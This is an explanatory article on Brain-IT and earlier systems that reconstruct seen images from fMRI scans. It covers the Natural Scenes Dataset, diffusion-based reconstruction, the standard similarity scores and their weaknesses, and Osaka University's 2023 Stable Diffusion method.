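# Brain-IT compared with earlier systems that reconstruct seen images from fMRI

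## How a seen image is reconstructed from a brain scan

Brain-IT is an AI system that generates a picture of what a person was looking at from a scan of their brain activity. Roman Beliy, Amit Zalcher, Jonathan Kogman, Navve Wasserman and Michal Irani built it at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, where Irani leads the group. They posted their paper online on 29 October 2025 and presented it in April 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The press covered the work widely in the autumn, after the team publicised it in September.

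Several groups had already built systems of this kind. In *Brain-IT*, the Weizmann team (Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues, 2025) argues for a new one because the best earlier reconstructions are "visually pleasing, yet often unfaithful" to what the person saw. Objects appear in the wrong position or colour, and parts of the photograph are missing or replaced by something else. Irani similarly told the journalist John Jeffay (2026), in *AI system that can 'read your mind' developed in Israel*, that existing models preserve an image's meaning reasonably well but make "mistakes in basic features such as composition and colour".

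A reconstruction can match the seen image in layout, meaning where things are and their coarse shapes and colours, and in content, meaning what the picture shows. Irani's complaint is mostly about layout. Her team reports that Brain-IT improves on both, and that it can be adapted to a new person with about an hour of scanning, giving results comparable to those of earlier systems trained on 40 hours.

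### What the scanner measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, by detecting changes in blood oxygen that reflect the activity of nearby nerve cells, as Guo, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of fMRI to Image Reconstruction*. The scanner measures these changes in small cubes of tissue called voxels. In the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), the collection of scans on which researchers have tested all the main systems discussed here, a voxel is 1.8 millimetres on each side. Each voxel is far larger than a nerve cell, and the scan combines the activity of all the cells inside it into one number.

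Some voxels in the visual parts of the brain respond to simple things such as edges, textures or a particular location, and others respond to faces or bodies, according to Live Science's *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity and turns them into pictures* (2026). The visual cortex also preserves the arrangement of the visual field, a property called retinotopy. A giraffe on the left of a picture activates different voxels from one on the right, so a scan can carry information about layout as well as content.

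Blood responds slowly. Benchetrit, Careil and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation*, expect the response to peak about five seconds after a picture appears. In NSD a new picture came up every four seconds, so the response to one picture peaks when the next is already on the screen. Researchers untangle the overlap with a general linear model, a step that *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* describes for these data. In its basic form, the model treats a voxel's signal over time as a sum of copies of a response curve h, one copy for each showing of a picture:

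signal(t) = β₁·h(t − t₁) + β₂·h(t − t₂) + … + noise

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the times at which the pictures appeared. Fitting the equation gives the β values, each of which is the size of that voxel's response to one showing. A decoder, which is a model that goes from brain activity to image features or an image, receives "the scan" as a list of these values, one per voxel. Beliy and colleagues use about 40,000 voxels per person, mostly in areas involved in vision.

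The same giraffe photograph produces a different list of numbers in every participant. Brains differ in size, so the lists differ in length, and patterns of activity also vary between people. Voxel number 12,000 in one brain has no particular counterpart in another, so a decoder fitted to one participant cannot simply be used on someone else. For most of the field's history, researchers have therefore had to collect a large amount of data from each person.

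### The Natural Scenes Dataset

NSD has an unusually large amount of data per person. Allen, St-Yves and colleagues, who describe it in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, scanned eight people in a 7-tesla machine, whose magnet is much stronger than those in most hospital scanners. Each person came in for 30 to 40 sessions over a year. The "40 hours" that papers in this field quote refers to 40 of these sessions, each about an hour long.

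The photographs came from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes. The participant looked at the centre of the screen while a square photograph, roughly as wide as a palm at arm's length, appeared for three seconds. The screen then went blank for one second before the next photograph appeared. The participant had to report which pictures had come up before.

The design called for each participant to see 10,000 photographs three times each. About 9,000 were unique to that person, and the other 1,000 were the same for all eight participants. This makes 73,000 distinct photographs in total, which matches the number of image-scan pairs that Beliy and colleagues report. Only four participants (numbers 1, 2, 5 and 7) completed all 40 sessions, so the number of distinct photographs participants saw was lower, at 70,566 by Allen and colleagues' count. Reconstruction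 papers usually report averages over those four people, as Brain-IT does for its main results.

Researchers train a decoder on the photographs unique to each participant and test it on the shared 1,000, which are left out of training. Because the test photographs are the same for everyone, researchers can compare reconstructions from different people and systems against the same original. The test photographs come from the same collection as the training ones, so the test covers new pictures but only of kinds already used in training.

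These systems reconstruct photographs shown on a screen to someone lying in a scanner. The Weizmann Institute has described Brain-IT as a "mind-reading" model; Jeffay, who quotes the label, adds that nobody has shown it reconstructing dreams or arbitrary thoughts. An earlier system from Osaka University was given the same label, and Shailee Jain, a computational neuroscientist who was not involved in that work, rejected it in Scientific American's *AI Can Re-create What You See from a Brain Scan*: "I don't think we're mind reading." A Princeton system that d'Oleire Uquillas describes in *Reading Minds (Almost)* produces its reconstructions within seconds, but it too works on what a person is looking at. Beliy and colleagues mention that reconstruction might one day help researchers study mental imagery and dreams. Those would be harder in at least one respect, since a dream leaves no photograph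 to train on or to check the result against.

### Decoding before diffusion models

Research on this task began before the image generators that made it famous. In 2008 Kendrick Kay, Jack Gallant and colleagues used scans of two people to identify which photograph each had been looking at. The data are still online as Gallant Lab's *Natural Images fMRI Data (vim-1)*. Identification means picking the right photograph out of a set, which is easier than reconstructing it. By 2011 Shinji Nishimoto, Gallant and others were reconstructing film clips from scans of three people. These early systems related voxels to hand-designed image features. Later ones used features from deep neural networks, and then generative adversarial networks, an earlier family of image generators. Limited training data was a problem, as the 2008 dataset has 1,750 training photographs per person. To address this, the Weizmann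 group's Beliy, Gaziv and colleagues (2019), in *From voxels to pixels and back*, paired a decoder with an encoder, which predicts brain activity from an image. The encoder turns a photograph into a predicted scan, and the decoder turns that scan back into a photograph. Training can reduce the difference between the result and the original, even if nobody has ever looked at that photograph in a scanner. The group could also train on scans without photographs, and Gaziv, Beliy and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised Natural Image Reconstruction and Large-scale Semantic Classification from Brain Activity*, extended the approach to naming the category of what a person saw. Guo and colleagues caution that some of the gain in image quality from this sort of extra training data may come from the model absorbing the style of the training pictures.

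### The recipe that diffusion-based systems share

The systems that followed from 2023 onwards share a two-stage structure, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Seeing Through the Brain*. A decoder first turns the voxels into image features. A pretrained image generator then produces a picture that fits those features.

Predicting image features first makes sense because brain data is limited. Each NSD participant provides responses to around 9,000 training photographs, far too few for a model to learn from scratch what the visible world looks like. Other models have already learned this from hundreds of millions of pictures, without any brain data, so the decoder only has to produce the right input for them.

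The features used to represent an image's content usually come from CLIP, a vision-language model with one network for pictures and another for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training pulls the embedding of a picture towards that of its own caption and pushes it away from those of other captions. A photograph of two giraffes, one of the examples in the Brain-IT paper, therefore ends up close to the phrase "two giraffes in a field" and to other photographs of giraffes, and far from a photograph of a kitchen. A CLIP embedding summarises content well but is vaguer about layout. A single embedding for the whole picture changes rather little when the photograph is mirrored.

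For every training photograph, researchers have the list of voxel responses, v, and can compute the CLIP embedding, e, from the photograph itself. They then look for a function f that brings f(v) as close as possible to e, often by making the total squared error small:

total error = Σ ‖f(v) − e‖², summed over the training photographs

The simplest f is a linear function, f(v) = Wv + b, where W has one weight for each pair of voxel and embedding entry. Many systems use a neural network instead. At test time, the system receives only the scan, and f(v) estimates the embedding of a photograph that the system was never given.

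That estimate goes to a diffusion model. To train such a model, developers add random noise to photographs, in amounts from slight to overwhelming, and adjust a neural network until it predicts the added noise well. To generate a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes a little at each step, until a clean picture is left after a few dozen steps. Every step is guided by a condition, in this case the embedding estimated from the scan. The starting noise could become almost any picture, but if the estimate is good, the model produces one of giraffes.

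If an embedding is vague about layout, the generator can put the giraffes almost anywhere. Many systems therefore also use the voxels to predict a rough version of the photograph, which might be two upright tan smears on green. They add some noise to this rough picture and start the diffusion from there. This works because diffusion models determine the broad arrangement of a picture before its details, a result that Beliy and colleagues take from a 2025 analysis by Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli. Systems that use this method can still differ in which features they predict, how they extract them from the voxels, and whether they retrain the generator. To extract features, Brain-IT groups voxels that behave alike across people.

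### The generative prior

A good deal of any reconstruction comes from the generator. Its training has left it with a detailed model of how photographs look, independent of any scan, and researchers call this the generative prior. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, where the idea has a simple form:

p(picture | scan) ∝ p(scan | picture) × p(picture)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate picture accounts for the scan. The second, the prior, measures how plausible the picture is as a photograph, regardless of the scan. Diffusion-based systems do not usually calculate the two factors separately, but they also rely more on the prior where the scan constrains the picture only weakly.

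Suppose the voxels in the giraffe example show only that the image contains tall animals on open grass. The generator can still return two sharp giraffes with patterned coats and a believable horizon, because photographs of tall animals on open grass often look like that. The coat pattern did not come from the scan. An estimated embedding nearer to zebras would have produced equally sharp zebras, so sharpness does not show how accurate the decoder is. Running the generator again on the same scan with different starting noise will change some details, and those details cannot have come from the scan.

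Beliy and colleagues attribute the visually appealing but unfaithful images of earlier systems partly to the diffusion model's prior, which can produce a realistic image with very little guidance from brain activity. They also fault the way those systems extract information from the voxels. Brain-IT also ends in a diffusion model, so it still relies on the prior, but the team expects that better features from the scan, especially for layout, will leave less of the image for the prior to fill in.

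## How reconstructions are scored

Most papers that test on NSD report the same eight scores, each comparing a reconstruction with the photograph the participant saw. *Multigranular Evaluation for Brain Visual Decoding* (Xia and Oztireli, 2026) describes how researchers treat four of the scores as low-level proxies for layout: PixCorr, SSIM and two tests based on the neural network AlexNet. The other four are proxies for content and use the networks Inception, CLIP, EfficientNet and SwAV.

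Much of the evidence on how well these scores work comes from *MindEye2* (Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues, 2024), which describes a diffusion-based system of the same name and reports how people judged its output. The system makes several pictures from each scan. One is blurry and contains little beyond patches of colour. Another, called "unrefined", comes from an image generator steered by the estimated CLIP embedding. A second generator cleans up the unrefined picture to produce the final, "refined" one. Each test photograph was shown three times, and the team averages a participant's responses to give the decoder a less noisy scan than a single viewing would.

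### Comparing pixels

PixCorr is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the pixel values of the two pictures. If xᵢ is the value of pixel i in the original, yᵢ is the value of the same pixel in the reconstruction, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over each picture, then:

PixCorr = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

A perfect copy scores 1 and an unrelated picture scores about 0. Overall brightness and contrast don't affect the score, so a washed-out copy also scores 1.

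Blurred reconstructions can get a higher PixCorr than sharp ones when the decoder can't determine an object's position. Suppose a bright object fills a tenth of a dark picture, and the scan shows only that it is equally likely to be in either of two neighbouring spots. A sharp guess scores 1 if it is right and −0.11 if it is wrong, which averages 0.44. A dim blur covering both spots scores 0.67 in either case. The wrong guess scores slightly worse than an unrelated picture because it is dark where the object should be and bright where it should not be.

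MindEye2's blurry reconstructions have a higher PixCorr than its finished ones (0.399 against 0.322), although hardly anyone would prefer the blurry ones.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small patches instead of single pixels. Zhou Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2004 to measure damage to images, such as the effects of compression. For a patch x of the original and the matching patch y of the reconstruction, the formula is:

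SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μₓ and μᵧ are the average brightness of each patch, σₓ² and σᵧ² are the variances, which measure contrast, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which measures how far light and dark areas coincide. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the denominator from getting close to zero in dark or flat patches. The terms with μ compare brightness, and the terms with σ compare contrast and pattern. The picture's score is the average over all patches, and a score of 1 means the two pictures are identical.

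SSIM works well for a compressed photograph, where every edge is still in its place. In a reconstruction from an fMRI scan, a patch of grass may look right even though no blade lines up with the original. The covariance between the two patches is then close to zero, so the reconstructed patch scores badly. A smooth green patch can score better because it adds no misplaced contrast.

Scotti and colleagues found several reasons to doubt SSIM. When they trained models from scratch on only 10 or 30 minutes of data from one person, training was unstable. Some models seemed to produce much the same nonsense for every scan, yet these outputs scored well on SSIM. SSIM also barely changes with the amount of training data. With one hour of scans from a new person instead of 40 hours, MindEye2's PixCorr falls from 0.322 to 0.195, while its SSIM falls only from 0.431 to 0.419.

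The team also gave its image generator the true CLIP embeddings of photographs, without using any brain data. It describes the resulting images as nearly identical to the originals, yet their SSIM was 0.232, about half of what MindEye2 gets from brain scans. The comparison is rough because the test used a different set of photographs. Still, SSIM alone seems unlikely to rank reconstructions reliably.

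### Comparing what neural networks detect

The other six scores compare features, the internal values a pretrained neural network computes when it processes an image. Researchers pass the original and the reconstruction through the same network and measure how similar their features are.

Four of these scores use two-way identification. It tests whether the correct pairing of original and reconstruction is more similar than a wrong pairing. Write φ(x) for the features of picture x, r for the Pearson correlation, xᵢ for original number i and yᵢ for its reconstruction. With N test photographs, the score is:

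two-way score = average over all i and all j ≠ i of [ 1 if r(φ(xᵢ), φ(yᵢ)) > r(φ(xᵢ), φ(yⱼ)), otherwise 0 ]

With 1,000 test photographs, each original goes through 999 comparisons. A system that ignored the scan would get about 50%.

The four versions differ in the network and in the layer that supplies the features:

- **Alex(2)** uses the second layer of AlexNet, an image-classification network from 2012. Early layers respond to edges, textures and patches of colour, and they keep a separate set of numbers for each part of the picture.
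- **Alex(5)** uses AlexNet's fifth layer, which responds to larger and more complex patterns. It still keeps a coarse map of where they are.
- **Inception** uses the last pooling layer of InceptionV3, a later classification network. Pooling averages over the whole picture, so this score depends mostly on what is there and very little on where.
- **CLIP** uses the final layer of a CLIP image network, so it rewards the right content much more than the right layout.

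Researchers group the AlexNet scores with PixCorr and SSIM, but the AlexNet scores measure something different. MindEye2's blurry pictures score higher than its finished ones on PixCorr and SSIM, but lower on Alex(2) (70.5% versus 96.1%) and Alex(5) (65.1% versus 98.6%). Blur removes the edges and textures that AlexNet responds to. The blurry pictures score 57.2% on CLIP, not far above chance.

The remaining two scores are distances, so lower is better. For each photograph, researchers calculate 1 − r(φ(x), φ(y)), where x is the original and y is its reconstruction, then average the results. One version uses EfficientNet-B1, a classification network, and the other uses SwAV, a network that learned from images without labels. The calculation uses no alternative pictures, so a system cannot do well merely because the alternatives are easy to rule out. MindEye2 has an EfficientNet distance of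 0.619 and a SwAV distance of 0.344. The near-copies that its generator made from true CLIP embeddings had distances of 0.240 and 0.029. These distances therefore show much more room for improvement than the two-way scores, which show little.

The formula for two-way identification follows the written definition in Scotti and colleagues' appendix, which compares each original with its own reconstruction and with other reconstructions. A program could instead compare each reconstruction with its own original and with other originals, and the results could differ. For example, under the written definition, a reconstruction so bland that it resembles almost every photograph can lower the score across the whole test set, because it is an alternative for every other original. Under the reverse method, it affects only its own comparisons.

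Earlier versions of the *MindEye2* paper swapped the labels on two retrieval scores, one for retrieving a picture from a scan and one for retrieving a scan from a picture, because a table of similarities was transposed. A later version corrected the labels, and the reconstruction scores did not change. MedARC's *MindEye2* code repository includes the notebook that computes the reconstruction scores, so other groups can run the same procedure on their own pictures.

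Scores also depend on which alternatives are used. *NSD-Imagery* (2025), a benchmark that covers both seen and imagined pictures, uses reconstructions of its 11 other stimuli as the alternatives, so its percentages are not comparable with those from the 1,000 NSD photographs, even though chance is 50% in both. Test sets also differ slightly within NSD. Some groups tested on 982 of the shared photographs because the last scanning sessions were not yet public.

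### How a high two-way score can hide misses

Recent systems mostly score above 90% on two-way identification. Xia and Oztireli, as well as Beliy and colleagues, criticise such scores as saturated, meaning so close to the maximum that they barely distinguish one system from another.

Brain-IT's CLIP score of 96.4% still leaves room for improvement. The system lost 3.6% of its comparisons, so on average about 36 of the 999 alternatives beat the right answer. The average doesn't show how these losses are spread across photographs. The system might do perfectly on 900 photographs and lose to 360 alternatives on each of the other 100. Or it might lose to exactly 36 alternatives every time, in which case it would never pick the right answer out of the full thousand.

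Most alternatives are easy to rule out because they show something else entirely. Scotti and colleagues count 14 zebra photographs in the test set. For one of these, a decoder that could recognise zebras but nothing else about the picture would rule out the 986 alternatives without zebras and, by guessing, about half of the 13 others. It would score 99.3% even if it got the number of zebras, their position and the background wrong. By the same arithmetic, a decoder that could only place each photograph in a group of 73 similar ones, and guessed within the group, would score 96.4%.

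Small differences near the top of the scale can therefore matter more than they appear to. An increase from 93.0% to 96.4% cuts the average number of better-matching alternatives from 70 to 36. The percentage does not show whether a viewer would notice the improvement.

### The scores that the Brain-IT paper adds

Beliy and colleagues report three further scores that differ more between systems, but they give them only for participant 1. This participant's data tend to produce good layout scores. For example, MindEye2's PixCorr is 0.374 for participant 1 and 0.283 for participant 7.

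The first addition is 1,000-way CLIP retrieval, a much stricter version of the two-way test. The correct pairing must be more similar than all 999 wrong ones, so chance is 0.1%. Brain-IT succeeds on 39.3% of the photographs, compared with 96.4% on the two-way test. Because the test still uses CLIP embeddings, it is stricter about content but not necessarily about layout. A reconstruction with the right objects in the wrong places could pass.

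Despite the similar name, the retrieval scores in the MindEye2 paper test an embedding predicted directly from the scan, not a reconstruction. Scotti and colleagues compare this embedding with those of 300 candidate photographs, and MindEye2 finds the right photograph 98.3% of the time. On 1,000-way CLIP retrieval, its reconstructions succeed for only 23.8% of the photographs. The larger pool and the different features account for some of that gap, but detail is probably also lost between the predicted embedding and the reconstruction.

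Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) is a distance that Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, and lower scores are better. It passes both pictures through a network, here AlexNet, and compares the features at each position in several layers. It then adds up the differences, using weights that Zhang's team fitted to people's judgements of which of two altered image patches looked closer to an original. Beliy and colleagues chose LPIPS because it agrees well with human judgement. However, LPIPS also inspired the part of Brain-IT that predicts layout, which uses features from a similar network called VGG. Brain-IT may therefore have some advantage on this score, which is close to what it was trained to do.

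Colour SSIM applies the SSIM formula to the red, green and blue values of a picture. The standard version first converts both pictures to greyscale, and a common formula for this is:

grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

Very different colours can produce the same grey. On a scale from 0 to 255, pure red becomes 76, and so does a dark green with a green value of 130. If a decoder turned a red wall into a dark green one, greyscale SSIM would give that area a perfect 1. Colour SSIM would give it about 0.33, the average of the three channels, because red and green would score almost 0 and only blue would match. Irani's criticism of earlier systems concerns colour as well as composition, so a score that ignores colour is a poor test of whether Brain-IT has fixed the problem.

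### Whether objects are in the right place

None of these scores directly measures whether an object is in the right place. PixCorr and SSIM are affected by misplaced objects, but also by blur and small shifts in texture. The AlexNet features contain some information about position, mixed with everything else the network detects. A low score could mean that an object is on the wrong side of the image, or that it is in the right place but the background is wrong.

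Xia and Oztireli propose a more direct test. A multimodal language model, which accepts images, lists the objects and their parts in the original and in the reconstruction, and a segmentation tool outlines each one. The researchers then measure overlap as intersection over union, the area both outlines cover divided by the area at least one covers. A reconstructed object of the right size scores about 0.33 if it is shifted sideways by half its width, and 0 if it is shifted by its full width.

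They applied this to 14 systems tested on NSD, not including Brain-IT. NeuroPictor had the highest overlap for foreground objects, at 29%, while NeuroVLA, another system from 2024, had 16%. The standard scores barely reflect this difference. In the figures that Beliy and colleagues collected, NeuroPictor gets 98.4% on Alex(5) and NeuroVLA gets 97.1%. NeuroVLA is ahead on PixCorr, at 0.265 against 0.229, so judging layout by PixCorr would favor the system that was worse at placing objects.

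To score content, Xia and Oztireli have the language model describe the reconstruction and compare that description with a human-corrected description of the original image. They score objects, attributes (including colour, texture, number and position) and relations separately. NeuroVLA did best overall on content, but it scored 65 out of 100 for objects and only 29 for attributes. It often reconstructed the right kind of object with the wrong properties, which a saturated CLIP score would not reveal.

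The method also has weaknesses. It finds outlines by name, so if the language model labels a blurry giraffe as a tree, the overlap score can drop even though the shape is in the right place. The researchers also chose how much weight each component gets in the overall scores. They report that the systems ranked consistently when they changed the language model, the prompts or the segmentation settings, so the large gaps are less likely to come from one faulty tool.

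### What people preferred

Scotti and colleagues recruited 58 people online to judge reconstructions. In each trial, a rater saw an original photograph with two reconstructions and chose the one more similar to it. The experiment mixed three comparisons of 1,200 trials each, with pictures from all four of the usual participants.

In one comparison, human raters did two-way identification, choosing between the correct reconstruction and a random one from the test set. They chose correctly 97.8% of the time. In earlier experiments of the same kind, the figure was 84.3% for Osaka University's first system and 95.6% for an improved version of MindEye2's predecessor. This test is also close to its ceiling, again because a random alternative usually shows something quite different.

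The second comparison set MindEye2's refined pictures against its unrefined ones. Raters chose the refined picture 71.9% of the time. The standard scores are split evenly:

| Score | Unrefined | Refined | Better on this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixCorr (higher is better) | 0.278 | 0.322 | Refined |
| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.328 | 0.431 | Refined |
| Alex(2) (higher is better) | 95.2% | 96.1% | Refined |
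| Alex(5) (higher is better) | 99.0% | 98.6% | Unrefined |
| Inception (higher is better) | 96.4% | 95.4% | Unrefined |
| CLIP (higher is better) | 94.5% | 93.0% | Unrefined |
| EfficientNet distance (lower is better) | 0.622 | 0.619 | Refined |
| SwAV distance (lower is better) | 0.343 | 0.344 | Unrefined |

The differences in the two distances are tiny, but all three two-way scores from the deeper layers are better for the pictures that people liked less. The unrefined pictures are visibly distorted. Apparently a network can detect the right features in a picture that looks wrong to a person.

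Even where the scores agree with the raters, it may be for an unrelated reason. In the first step of refinement, a second diffusion model redraws the picture, guided by a caption predicted from the scan. According to Scotti and colleagues, this makes the picture look better without much effect on the scores. In the second step, they blend the result with the blurry picture in a ratio of four to one, which raises the low-level scores but hardly changes how the picture looks. The large gains in PixCorr and SSIM therefore probably come from the blending rather than from the redrawing that people notice.

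Human preference is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness. The raters had to judge similarity to the original photograph, but a distorted picture may seem less similar simply because it does not look like a photograph. Scotti and colleagues also ran a check that does not use the original. They used an encoder to predict brain activity from each reconstruction, then correlated the prediction with the actual scan. Across the visual cortex, the correlation was 0.384 for the unrefined pictures and 0.373 for the refined ones, a small difference in favor of the unrefined pictures, although raters preferred the refined ones. The team suggests that refinement makes the pictures look more natural but somewhat reduces their agreement with the brain data.

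Realism impressed raters less in the third comparison, which set MindEye2 against Brain-Diffuser, a 2023 system by Furkan Ozcelik and Rufin VanRullen, with both trained on one hour of data per person. Raters chose MindEye2 only 53.0% of the time, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.044). Scotti and colleagues found that in the trials MindEye2 lost, both reconstructions were often poor. MindEye2's was a realistic picture of the wrong thing, while Brain-Diffuser's was distorted but still had some recognisable features of the original.

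## Osaka University's Stable Diffusion reconstructions of 2023

Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto at Osaka University built the oldest system in the Brain-IT paper's comparison. Nishimoto had also worked on the 2011 reconstructions of film clips. They posted their paper, *High-resolution image reconstruction with latent diffusion models from human brain activity*, in November 2022 and presented it at the 2023 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR). Their system used Stable Diffusion, a publicly available model that normally generates images from written descriptions. They did not retrain any part of it, and they fitted only linear models to the brain data.

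### Two predictions from one scan

Stable Diffusion does most of its computation on a compressed version of a picture, called a latent. One network reduces a 512 by 512 pixel colour picture from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, arranged in a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position. Another network expands the grid back into pixels. A latent is well suited to carrying layout because the grid keeps the picture's arrangement, so the numbers at its top left describe the top left of the picture.

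Stable Diffusion normally receives content as the CLIP text embedding of a caption. It uses a long form of this embedding, with 768 numbers for each of 77 positions in the caption.

Takagi and Nishimoto predicted both inputs from the scan. For each training photograph, they had the voxel responses, v, and could compute the latent, z, from the photograph and the text embedding, c, from its caption. They then fitted one linear model from v to z and another from v to c. According to *Reconstructing the Mind's Eye* (Scotti, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced MindEye, the two models used different selections of voxels. Separate selections make sense because different voxels are most informative about layout and about content.

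Both models use ridge regression, which adds a penalty to the ordinary squared error:

total error = Σ ‖Wv + b − y‖² + λ‖W‖², where the sum runs over the training examples

Here y is the target (z or c), ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because each entry of y has a separate weight for each of many voxels, the responses are noisy, and neighbouring voxels often rise and fall together. Suppose two voxels carry the same signal and their weights should add up to 1. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fit the data, and so do 100.5 and −99.5, but the second pair would magnify any difference in noise between the voxels about a hundredfold. Its squared weights add up to about 20,000, compared with 0.5 for the first pair, so ridge regression gives the first pair.

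The penalty also makes uncertain predictions bland. When the voxels carry little information about an entry of z or c, the penalty shrinks the weights towards zero, and the prediction moves towards its average over all training photographs.

For a new scan, the two models give estimates ẑ and ĉ. The estimate ẑ corresponds to a rough picture, and the system adds noise to it before Stable Diffusion starts work:

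noisy latent = √a · ẑ + √(1 − a) · ε

In this formula, ε is random noise, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the estimate is kept. With a = 0.25, for example, the formula multiplies ẑ by 0.5 and the noise by 0.87. Fine detail disappears, but large areas of light and dark still influence the result. Stable Diffusion then removes the noise, guided by ĉ, and its final network expands the cleaned latent into pixels.

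### Why the group left the networks alone

On their project page, Takagi and Nishimoto stress that their method doesn't require training or fine-tuning a deep network. This made it much easier to run, because it uses ridge regression, which has an exact solution that can be found with standard linear algebra. Training a deep network takes many small adjustments, and the network may memorise the training scans.

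This design also made the results easier to interpret. The researchers did not fine-tune Stable Diffusion on brain data, so whatever the system learned about the relation between scans and photographs had to be in the two linear models. A linear model can only multiply each voxel's response by a weight and add up the results. If that is enough to predict part of an embedding, the voxels must carry the information in a fairly direct form. With a large neural network between the scan and the embedding, researchers would find it harder to tell how directly the voxels carry it.

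Besides reconstructing images, Takagi and Nishimoto studied how the latent, the text condition and different parts of the denoising network relate to distinct brain functions. Interpretation was half the paper's purpose, and they wanted to use the brain to understand diffusion models and vice versa.

Another advantage was that the group could replace the latent, the text condition or the generator separately and measure what changed. It designed its next study this way. However, the method was considerably less accurate than MindEye and later systems, which trained large networks on the same scans.

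### Tests on four participants

Takagi and Nishimoto worked with the usual four NSD participants. The MindEye paper, which uses the same data split, lists 982 test photographs and 24,980 individual training responses. Each test scan is an average over three showings, as with MindEye2.

The Osaka system generated five pictures for each test photograph, each from different starting noise. Takagi and Nishimoto averaged the scores of all five, so their figures describe a typical output. MindEye generates 16 pictures per scan and keeps the one whose CLIP embedding is closest to an embedding predicted from the scan. This selection is legitimate because it does not use the original photograph, but it gives MindEye some advantage over a system scored on every picture it makes.

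Averaged over the four participants, the original Osaka method scored between 71.0% and 81.8% on two-way identification, depending on the network and layer that supplied the features. With Inception it scored 74.3%, so a wrong pairing matched better than the right one about a quarter of the time. On the early layer of AlexNet, participant 1 scored 85.1% and participant 7 scored 77.5%.

Human raters did better than any of these networks, scoring 84.3% in the MindEye2 study. People may be better at recognising blurred or distorted objects than networks trained mostly on clear photographs.

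### What the follow-up added

In June 2023, Takagi and Nishimoto tested three additions to their method in *Improving visual image reconstruction from human brain activity using latent diffusion models*. They began from a weakness in their earlier pictures, which kept the meaning of the originals but were blurrier than Stable Diffusion's normal output. They concluded that the text condition was vulnerable to noise in the estimates from brain activity.

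The researchers first added a written caption. BLIP, an image-captioning model, normally extracts features from a photograph with one network and writes a caption from them with another. They used ridge regression to predict these features from voxels in six groups of visual regions, from early visual cortex to the parietal lobe. BLIP's second network then wrote a caption from the predicted features, which went into Stable Diffusion as ordinary text.

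This detour plausibly helps because a noisy estimate of a text embedding may not resemble the embedding of any real caption, and Stable Diffusion's developers never trained it on such inputs. A generated sentence always produces the kind of embedding the model was trained on. The drawback is that the sentence can turn an ambiguous prediction into a definite error. If it mentions zebras, Stable Diffusion will draw zebras, even if the predicted features were halfway between zebras and giraffes.

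Takagi and Nishimoto's second addition, which concerned layout, replaced the linear estimate of the latent with a picture from a method that Guohua Shen, Yukiyasu Kamitani and colleagues published in 2019. The method predicts a neural network's features from the scan and searches for an image with matching features, using a generative adversarial network (GAN) to keep the result looking like a picture. This search takes much more computation than a linear prediction. Brain-IT later used a related search to produce its rough picture.

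The third addition was depth, the distance from the camera to each part of the scene. The group predicted the internal features of a depth-estimation model from the voxels and turned them into a depth image. A version of Stable Diffusion that accepts depth as well as text then generated the picture.

The researchers added the three inputs one after another. These are their average two-way identification scores for the four participants:

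| Features compared | Original | With caption | With caption and GAN | With caption, GAN and depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, early layer | 75.9% | 88.5% | 86.6% | 85.5% |
| CLIP, middle layer | 71.0% | 80.9% | 81.9% | 79.6% |
| CLIP, late layer | 76.8% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 86.6% |
| AlexNet, early layer | 81.4% | 85.2% | 88.0% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet, middle layer | 81.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 92.1% |
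| AlexNet, late layer | 81.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 89.8% |
| Inception | 74.3% | 85.8% | 86.4% | 84.3% |

The caption made by far the largest difference. It raised every average, with the biggest gain, 12.6 points, on the early layer of CLIP. A caption contains little information about layout, but it also made the pictures sharper, which gives the early layers more edges and textures to detect. The gain therefore need not mean that objects moved closer to their correct positions.

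The GAN picture raised six of the seven averages, mostly by a point or two, but its effect varied widely between participants. On the early layer of AlexNet, participant 7's score rose from 79.9% to 87.5%, while participant 5's fell from 83.4% to 80.9%. Participant 5's score also fell by 7.2 points on the early layer of CLIP. The more elaborate estimate of layout therefore did not reliably improve the scores.

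Using depth raised only the average score based on CLIP's late layer, which improved for all four participants. The other six averages fell. Takagi and Nishimoto found that a good depth estimate made pictures look fairly similar from run to run, while a wrong one did considerable damage because depth strongly influences the generated picture. Consistency between runs is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, since a wrong depth estimate would introduce the same error into every run.

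### Photographs that Stable Diffusion had already seen

After publishing the first paper, Takagi and Nishimoto noticed that some of the photographs shown in the scanner were also in Stable Diffusion's training data. About 7% of the test photographs (roughly 70) and three of the paper's 35 example images were in LAION-5B, the collection of web images from which that data was drawn. If Stable Diffusion had memorised a photograph, it might have been able to reproduce it from only a little information in the scan.

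The researchers removed the overlapping photographs and recalculated the scores. Inception identification stayed at 74.3%, and the scores based on CLIP and AlexNet did not change. This is reasonably strong evidence against a large effect from the overlap. If the overlapping photographs had scored 100%, the others would have had to average about 72.4% to produce an overall score of 74.3%, so removing the overlap would have lowered the score by almost two points.

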